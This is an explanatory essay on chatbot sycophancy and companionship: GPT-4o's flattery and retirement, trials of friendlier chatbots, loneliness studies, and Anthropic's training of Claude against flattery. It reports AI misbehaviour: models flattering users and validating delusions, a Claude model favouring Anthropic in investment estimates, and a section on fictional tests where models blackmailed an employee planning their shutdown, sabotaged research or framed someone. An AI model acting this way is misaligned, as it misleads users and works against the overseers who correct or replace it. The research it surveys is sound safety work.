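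It is hard to tell how much harm GPT-4o caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model of the most popular chatbot for over a year, so most cases would involve it even if it were no worse than its rivals. ChatGPT also had hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would have fallen ill during those months whatever it wrote. OpenAI says nobody yet knows to what extent AI causes such crises.

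### OpenAI's estimates of attachment

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates, based on a sample of conversations, that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, those are about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

These figures count people rather than messages. The first is far below the 4% of British adults who reported daily emotional use, as expected, since many people look for comfort without becoming attached. Because the conditions are so rare, small errors in detection could distort both figures. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those errors would account for two thirds of the 0.15%. Any cases it missed would make the figures too low.

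The estimates also don't measure GPT-4o's effect on people, because OpenAI's safety team made them after GPT-5 had replaced it as the default. Without a comparable figure from the spring, there is no way to tell whether the more flattering model left more people attached.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media later found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

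Many users were furious. Some had lost a model their work depended on, but for others the loss was personal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday Altman had promised to bring the model back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology.

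After users revolted, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers. GPT-5, the less validating model, remained the default. Free users who had grown attached to GPT-4o had to pay to get it back.

### Code Orange

In October, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

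OpenAI declared a code orange in the spring to deal with sycophancy and another in October about growth. Between the two, Google released an image generator that went viral, and its Gemini app briefly passed ChatGPT at the top of the app store. Altman said in mid-October that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Customers could choose its personality, and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. The same month, OpenAI reported a 65% cut in the rate of responses that fell short of its mental health guidelines.

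Altman went further in December, when he declared a "code red" and asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Data of this kind had helped to spoil the April update. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That answer is reasonable but incomplete. In the invented example, approval does no harm at a weight of 0.2, and a developer that ignored users altogether would miss real faults. But keeping the balance requires tests that can detect flattery when users enjoy it, and managers who heed those tests when the growth figures look good. A large British trial has also examined whether short-term approval is any guide to a person's wellbeing.

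### The retirement, and how many people 0.1% is

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models had improved personalities and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI didn't mention harm in the notice, but To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping the model partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

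News reports' estimates of how many people the 0.1% represents range from 100,000 to 800,000, because OpenAI's notice didn't give the total it was calculated from. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, assumed 100 million daily users, which gives 100,000. Editor J, in *GPT-4o Retires*, arrived at 800,000 and attributed it to ChatGPT's paid subscriber base, but that would require 800 million subscribers. The number almost certainly came from the last official count at the time, which was 800 million weekly users, paying or not, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week*.

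"Each day" suggests that OpenAI meant a share of daily users. If so, 800,000 is too high, since fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day than in a given week. But 100,000 is probably too low, because it would mean ChatGPT had only 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the number in the hundreds of millions as early as spring 2025. People were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day that June, an average of 26 each if there were only 100 million users. The most plausible figure is a few hundred thousand.

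The percentage also understates how much people wanted the model. OpenAI cited low use as a reason to remove GPT-4o, but it had limited the model to subscribers paying at least $20 a month and made them select it from a submenu for every new chat. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access.

### The users' case for keeping it

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against GPT-4o's retirement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt one night in April 2025, the same month Adam Raine died. He also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, said her AI persona had made her more confident. She feared that removing GPT-4o could lead to suicides.

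Such testimony deserves weight, partly because a suicide that someone decides against usually leaves no public trace, while a death may lead to a lawsuit and a newspaper investigation. Nobody has counted how often each happens. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that isolated or neurodivergent people could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills. She also warned that some users would grieve for the model as they would for a friend. Withdrawing it therefore hurt paying users, most of whom had come to no harm from using it.

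Users' gratitude doesn't show that the flattery was what helped them, however. Someone GPT-4o comforted can't know how well a less sycophantic model would have done, and the Stanford psychiatrists' comparison suggests that a chatbot can be supportive and still push back more. People with a delusion may also be grateful to a model that encourages it. The users' strongest complaint is about how OpenAI withdrew the model. The company gave fifteen days' notice, although Altman had said in August that it would watch how many people used GPT-4o before deciding when to retire it. After the first removal, Platformer had argued that people should have at least several months to switch models.

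### Demand and restraint

User demand changed GPT-4o. OpenAI trained it on users' choices, then picked HH over its own testers' objections because users liked it and came back. These changes didn't require anyone to plan a companion. The flattery also affected people who weren't looking for company. For example, ChatGPT persuaded a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The training produced a general tendency to please, which made ChatGPT feel like a friend to some users.

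OpenAI's reversals are ambiguous evidence of restraint. It withdrew HH quickly, but its most vocal users were mocking the model in public at the time, so it was responding to one group of users after listening to another. Retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 went against what devoted users wanted, but by then few people used the model and the company faced many lawsuits over it. GPT-5 is better evidence, because OpenAI made it less validating than its previous default model and kept it as the default through a user revolt and a period of slower growth. Within months, however, the company was making the model warmer again and asking staff to make better use of user signals.

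The case also offers some evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed. Until 2025 its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not search conversations for signs of distress. The company now looks for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it can alert parents. It made these changes after users had come to harm, and there is no evidence in the usage figures that a growing share of companion use forced them. OpenAI's push for popularity also took resources away from an entertainment product. During the December code red, it paused side projects such as its Sora video generator for eight weeks so that staff could work on ChatGPT.

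## The British trial of friendlier and colder chatbots

OpenAI released its April 2025 update partly because users in a short test liked it and came back. A British trial that began that month examined how well such approval lasts and whether users benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave about 2,000 adults chatbots that differed in how hard they tried to befriend people, and followed the participants for four weeks. Most of the researchers worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute.

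### Making one model warmer or colder

Existing chatbots differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, so the researchers took a single model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and varied its manner with a steering vector. Llama represents each token of a conversation as a long list of numbers, known as activations. It revises the list in one layer after another before it predicts the next token. A steering vector is a second list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is running. If h is the original list and v the steering vector, the later layers receive

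h + λv

in place of h. The multiplier λ sets the dose. At zero the model behaves as usual. The trial used five values: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. With a positive λ, Llama joked, simulated emotion, disclosed things about itself and showed interest in the user. With a negative one it was formal and impersonal.

To find v, the researchers had language models write about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They left Llama's weights unchanged and trained only v, until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They tried this at several layers and chose layer 31, where the vector strongly affected manner but had very little effect on coherence.

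A system prompt would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The researchers tested this with simulated users who, partway through a conversation, asked the chatbot to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. The prompted models shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered Llama shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Participants in the trial could therefore do little to change their assigned version by asking.

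Within the range used in the trial, the vector hardly changed Llama's scores on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But Llama's sycophancy score rose steadily with friendliness, from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, so the gap between its versions was smaller. The friendlier chatbots were still probably more flattering, and the results don't separate people's response to warmth from their response to agreement.

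### Who talked to which version

The month-long study began with 2,028 adults, the same people whose survey answers produced the 33% figure for emotional and social use. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 reached the end. Participants were paid to talk to one of five versions of Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person's version, whether they discussed their own lives or British government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

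Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. They came from the same pool but were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so comparisons of a month of use with a single session provide weaker evidence than comparisons between versions.

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from the psychology of addiction between liking, which is the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, which is the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing long after it stops being fun. The researchers measured liking with ratings after every conversation, and wanting mainly by asking people each Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over.

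The table compares the two friendlier versions with the two colder ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Friendlier minus colder, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
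| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

### Liking faded and attachment grew

The 7.4-point lead in engagement is an average over the month. The friendlier versions led by 11 points on the first day and by 4 by the twentieth session. Ratings of the friendlier versions fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the colder versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people rating the colder versions higher. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the lead would have disappeared in the seventh week, but the trial stopped after four weeks and the ratings may have levelled off.

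Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster among people with friendlier versions. Meanwhile, people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined, so the bond was not deepening as a friendship does. Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting the chatbot had become decoupled from liking it.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the friendlier chatbots lost some of their appeal. The researchers measured wanting with a single question, and most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. The extra rise for friendlier versions was barely statistically significant. As a behavioural test, the researchers also told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye, which took unpaid time. About 44% did so, but the friendlier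 versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest.

Over the month, sadness at parting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, which the researchers treat as a sign of possible dependency. They estimate that one more person would join this group for every 23 given a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one. The number falls to 11 if the friendlier chatbot also discusses personal matters and the colder one politics. The figures reflect only the direction of each person's trend, so the group includes people whose feelings barely changed. The risk is worth watching, but being in this group is far from a diagnosis of dependency.

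Appeal and attachment both peaked at the moderate dose of friendliness, λ = 0.5, and fell at the highest. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

### No gain in health, and a change in beliefs

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. People with friendlier chatbots did no better on either score than people with colder ones. The estimates rule out benefits larger than 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and 0.10 for social health, both of which would be small. Friendlier chatbots lifted people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the month.

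Everyone in this comparison used a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether using one is better than using none. The topic mattered slightly. People who discussed their own lives ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed policy. Compared with the group that had a single session, people who discussed policy had improved, and people who discussed their own lives had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal conversations lacked a benefit more than they caused direct harm, although the single-session group may have differed in other ways.

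Using a friendlier chatbot for a month also made people more likely to say that AI in general seems conscious and, by a smaller margin, that it really is, although most still thought it wasn't. A single session had no detectable effect on belief that AI really is conscious when people were asked a month later.

Memory of past conversations made little difference. It made people slightly more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and AI as seemingly conscious, but had no effect on the chatbot's appeal or people's health. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a five-day trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people asked for relationship advice. How close they felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. But five days gives memories little time to accumulate, and products now keep them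 for years.

### A hundred models over three years

Kirk and colleagues tested whether chatbots on the market were becoming friendlier, using 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by large developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and smaller ones. Each model answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored every reply for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year, give or take about a quarter of a point. The median model from 2025 behaved like Llama at a dose of λ = 0.28. The closest of the trial's five doses was 0.5, which people found most appealing and grew most attached to.

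This is direct evidence for the second part of the drift claim, that developers are changing how their models behave. It covers many companies, whereas the GPT-4o affair concerned one. Using a model as the grader is a limited concern, because scoring every model too high by the same amount would not produce a trend, though scoring newer models' fluency as warmth could. The prompts came from the researchers' own test set and each model replied only once, so the scores may not reflect how the models behave in long conversations in finished apps.

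The survey can't show why the scores rose. Deliberate design, a by-product of training on approval, or training new models on text written by earlier chatbots would each produce the same rise. Only with internal documents or testimony could researchers distinguish among these causes. Not every developer kept moving in that direction, since OpenAI made GPT-5 less effusive in August 2025.

The trial shows that the chatbots people use can affect their demand for AI companionship. After a month, people randomly assigned to a friendlier chatbot were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future than those assigned to a colder one. A single session made no such difference a month later. People may not act on the intentions they report in a questionnaire, but some of the demand that companies cite as a reason to build warmer models may come from people's experience with models that are already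 warm.

### Why the link with heavy use is not proof of harm

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on the earlier OpenAI and MIT trial, which followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. When the results first came out in March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) described differences between these conditions, such as more loneliness with personal conversations. The revised paper reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions, but it still links heavy use to worse outcomes.

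Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment. But nobody assigned the participants an amount of use. Suppose a man's marriage breaks down in the second week of the study. He begins talking to ChatGPT for an hour every evening, and he ends the study lonelier than he began it. The data would show a heavy user who got lonelier, though the separation caused both the heavy use and the loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely he was on the first day wouldn't help, because the separation came later. OpenAI described these links as "correlations, while not causal".

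The link may still be partly causal. The averages could also hide harm to a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a parallel study of more than 3 million conversations, found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. A sample of one or two thousand ordinary adults contains few such people, which also limits the British trial.

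### Experiments on loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence in favour of companions. People reported how lonely they felt before and after one session with a companion, which relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In another experiment, people talked to a companion every day for a week. To Vima reports that this study had about 1,100 participants and found an average fall in loneliness of 16 points on a 100-point scale. The relief depended especially on whether people felt heard.

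Longer trials that compared chatbots with other activities have been less favourable to chatbots. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment with 296 first-term students at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, though the chatbot improved mood more than the journal did. Those who texted a person were also the most likely to continue after the study.

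That comparison somewhat favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the paired students had already met briefly in person and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats. Students also have plenty of people nearby, and the researchers think a companion might do more for isolated older adults. A smaller trial had a similarly flat result. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent ten minutes a day for three weeks on either a companion or word games, and the companion had no significant overall effect on their social health.

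These results can be reconciled if a companion relieves loneliness for a while without changing how lonely a person is overall. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt around the time of a conversation, while the Canadian researchers used a standard loneliness questionnaire at the beginning and end of two weeks. The British trial also fits this explanation, since it found brief lifts in mood but no lasting difference in health. Short-lived relief still has value, especially to someone who is awake at night with nobody to call.

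Two newer experiments changed how much people used AI, which Fang and colleagues had left to the participants. In France, Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a large sample of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The group asked to talk became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. This is the clearest experimental evidence of harm so far, but the AI may not be the only cause, because the instruction also made people examine their private lives every day and the control group had no comparable task. In the British trial, where everybody talked to an AI, those who discussed their own lives also fared slightly worse than those who discussed policy.

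In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the rest for a single day. A browser extension blocked the sites. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the ban ended. The group's mood and broader wellbeing did not change measurably, and they worked about as much as before.

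Expectation could explain some of this, since people who give up a technology for two weeks know what they are supposed to gain. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although the researchers got similar results after adjusting for this. If the effect is real, it counts against the view that AI harms people's social lives mainly through companionship, because about 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3% of their conversations with it concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that during the ban they had asked family members for recipes or colleagues for ideas, and even an assistant with no personality could displace that kind of contact.

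None of these experiments lasted longer than about a month, and the evidence over longer periods is only observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Users who continued to use the app intensively or for companionship reported lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people statistically accounted for most of this association. The associations were small, and time with others, later use and later wellbeing were all measured in the same survey, so people may have turned to the app because they were already seeing less of their friends.

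### Training on first impressions

Developers usually collect preferences from single interactions. In the British trial, the friendlier versions had an 11-point advantage on the first day, which fell to 4 points within a month. A reward signal based on first-day ratings would therefore have overstated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold, and rewarding friendliness would not have made the chatbots more helpful. Such training would tend to settle near the moderate level of friendliness, where attachment was also greatest, because people disliked the highest level.

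Waiting longer before asking people would only partly solve this. Even at the end of the month, they rated the friendlier versions as more engaging, so a developer using those ratings would still choose warmth, though by a smaller margin. Return rates could be a worse guide than ratings because they reflect how much people want to use a chatbot more than how much they enjoy it, so one that people enjoyed less but missed more might score well. OpenAI promised after the April update to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which could lead to quite different models depending on whether the company asks people how they are or counts how often they return.

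Flattery may keep its appeal longer than friendliness does. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal dilemmas for three weeks with a version of GPT-4o prompted to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging, while another group talked to no chatbot (1,364 participants in all). People who used the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood over the three weeks, whereas in the British trial that feeling declined. They also became less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people. When another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said that it understood them or was easy to talk to, and they were no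 more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality is therefore a weak safeguard.

Two features of the trial limit how far its findings apply to current products. It used Llama-3.1-70B, which was well behind the leading models even in 2025, and a more capable chatbot might stay interesting for longer. Participants were also paid to turn up every day, so the trial could not measure whether they would have quit out of boredom. But a developer can run the same kind of trial on its own model, with random assignment, several weeks of use and questions about health as well as approval. It would need roughly 6,300 people in each group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. Time is a bigger constraint than the number of participants. OpenAI released its two flattering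 versions of GPT-4o about a month apart, and a trial like the British one would have taken that whole month.

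## Claude: personal advice as an alignment problem

OpenAI learned from user complaints how flattering GPT-4o had become. Anthropic looked for the same fault in ordinary conversations with Claude, then trained its next models to avoid it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes both steps, which are the clearest case so far of a developer treating a pattern of use as an alignment problem. It is less clear whether such work diverts effort from severe risks, such as models that deceive or sabotage the people who run them, or helps to reduce those risks.

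### Where Claude flattered people

Anthropic's researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one for each user, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, for example whether to take a job. That is about twice the 2.9% that Anthropic classed as emotional in 2025, but the new category also includes unemotional questions, such as those about savings. Of the 37,657 conversations, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

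Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked the conversations for sycophancy, judging whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, gave no more praise than an idea deserved, and spoke frankly. By this standard, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality. In relationship conversations, it often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

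Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic had the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Its percentages imply roughly 1,100 of the 3,400 sycophantic conversations, or a third, were about relationships. Spirituality had a higher rate of sycophancy but fewer conversations.

People disputed Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, against an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of those where the user didn't. But pushback explains little of the difference between topics. If it had the same effect everywhere, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate for relationships by about half a percentage point, while the actual gap is about 18 points. The one-sidedness of the accounts, which Anthropic also mentions, probably matters more, because someone asking about a husband,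 unlike someone asking about a rash, usually leaves out another person's side of the story.

### Training against flattery

The researchers identified the kinds of pushback that tended to make Claude give in, such as users criticising its first assessment or sending many details that favour only their side. They built artificial conversations around these patterns and had Claude write two replies to each. A separate copy of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have.

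In an invented example, a woman writes that her sister forgot her birthday and asks whether to cut off contact. Claude suggests talking to the sister first, and the woman answers with nine older grievances. Claude could then agree that the sister is toxic, or it could acknowledge that the woman is hurt but point out that it still knows only her side. The grader should prefer the second reply, and training then makes similar replies more likely. If the woman chose between the replies that evening, as ChatGPT users did in the comparisons that helped train GPT-4o, she might well choose the one that agreed with her.

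Anthropic's method therefore replaces the user's verdict with the company's written idea of good advice. This guards against flattery, but users who push back are sometimes right, and a model that learns to stand by its advice may also do so when the advice is wrong. A test that counts only sycophancy would miss this. Anthropic acknowledges that good advice must also be honest and leave people free to decide for themselves. It has begun to track both qualities in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

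To test whether the training had worked, the researchers used real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and which people had shared through its feedback button. They gave each new model the first part of a conversation as if it had written Claude's side itself. This made it harder for the new model to change course, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell across personal guidance as a whole. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy, and an older model changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

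Anthropic cautions that it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training. Many things change between one model and the next, and it had no copy of Opus 4.7 without that training for comparison. The choice of test conversations may also have favoured the new model. Older models had failed in all of them, so a model with different weak spots would do better on them even if it flattered people just as often overall. Anthropic also used Claude models as graders and checked only a small subset by hand, so the new models could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that Claude recognises. The test conversations were deliberately difficult, so the halving doesn't mean that the 25% rate in ordinary use fell to 12.5%.

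### High-stakes questions

Many of the guidance conversations were high-stakes. People asked about medicine doses, infant care, immigration routes and credit card debt. According to Anthropic, Claude appropriately admitted its limits and recommended a human professional. But that recommendation is little use to some users, who had turned to AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. Anthropic said it planned to create evaluations for these areas as a first step toward working out how to judge safety in them, especially for people who have no other source of help.

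Anthropic had chosen relationships for its training by counting sycophantic replies, without weighting them by how much harm each could do. Bad advice about a drug dose can injure someone within hours, while a person given bad advice about a boyfriend usually has time to reconsider. Conversations about health were also more than twice as common as those about relationships. The count was a reasonable place to start, since Anthropic could already measure sycophancy and had a clear failure to correct. Still, the volume of a personal use helped decide what alignment researchers worked on first, and the high-stakes evaluations were only planned.

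Some bad advice would also pass a sycophancy test. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, describes an experiment in which Claude estimated the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Someone deciding where to put their savings would have no way of noticing the difference.

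### From giving advice to refusing blackmail

The best evidence that work on advice can help with severe risks comes from a different Anthropic project. The company had found that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, tried to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, where it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

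| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenes like the tests, in which the AI doesn't misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenes, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of those scenes with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

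In the advice conversations, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and Claude helps them think it through. Training on these conversations was as effective as training on the largest set of test-like scenes, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model therefore learned how to behave when acting itself from advising other people. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training on test-like scenes improved the test results but had little effect on the audit results.

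The quality of the advice in the training data mattered more than the advice format. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the model still misbehaved in 19% of tests, hardly better than with no additional training.

These dilemmas also had little to do with loneliness or love. One concerned a copyright dispute over AI-generated content, and Anthropic's researchers wrote the material to prevent blackmail, not to reflect users' most common questions. The experiment shows that training a model on careful advice can improve its behavior in other situations, but it doesn't show that training Claude to be frank about people's relationships makes it less likely to blackmail anyone. A direct test would be to train a model only on the relationship conversations and then give it the blackmail scenarios.

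Such a test might not succeed. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and his assessment draws on more recent models than Sonnet 4.

Some results in *Teaching Claude Why* suggest the same thing. Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a different name, as though some of its good conduct were tied to the character called Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Kutasov and colleagues found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewards cheating.

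Evans is more hopeful. He thinks that training a model to behave well in one narrow area may improve its behaviour more broadly, just as narrow bad training has made models misbehave in many other ways in experiments. Either can happen, and at present developers seem able to tell which has happened only by testing the model in situations far from its training. Work on personal advice may therefore help with severe risks, but a developer can't count on that when deciding where to assign researchers.

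### Warmth and accuracy

Users' liking for warm chatbots matters largely because warmth affects more than tone. In the British trial, adding the friendliness vector to Llama also raised its sycophancy score. Two of the researchers who later ran the three-week study of sycophantic chatbots had already examined how warmth affects accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, and then asked the original and warm versions factual questions.

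The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, higher than any of these averages.) The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

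The researchers tested several other explanations. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't generally damaged them. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 7.0 points. In the most convincing check, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on the same conversations with cold replies. Those versions did about as well as the originals, and sometimes much better. Asking the models to be warm through a system prompt also increased errors, though less consistently.

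A developer that makes an assistant warmer to please people who want company therefore risks more errors for its other users, including people who are sad when they ask about a medicine. Standard knowledge tests wouldn't reveal the damage.

The trade-off between warmth and accuracy may be avoidable, however. Ibrahim and colleagues trained for warmth and included nothing in the training to protect accuracy. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the company also trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically. Sycophancy still fell between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but this is weak evidence because nobody measured whether Opus 4.7 was as warm as its predecessor. Even so, the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't rule out a model that is kind and also corrects people, as many doctors do.

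### What emotional conversations do to a model

Emotional conversations can also change the model's behaviour as they happen. A language model can imitate many characters, and developers train it to behave by default as one of them, the helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how far a model has moved away from that character. The researchers had three openly available models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the models' default behaviour. This gives a direction inside the model, and a reply's position along it indicates how much the model is behaving like an assistant.

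The researchers next had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems, or the nature of AI. All three models being tested stayed close to the assistant in conversations about code or writing, but moved well away from it when the conversation resembled therapy or the user asked what it was like to be an AI.

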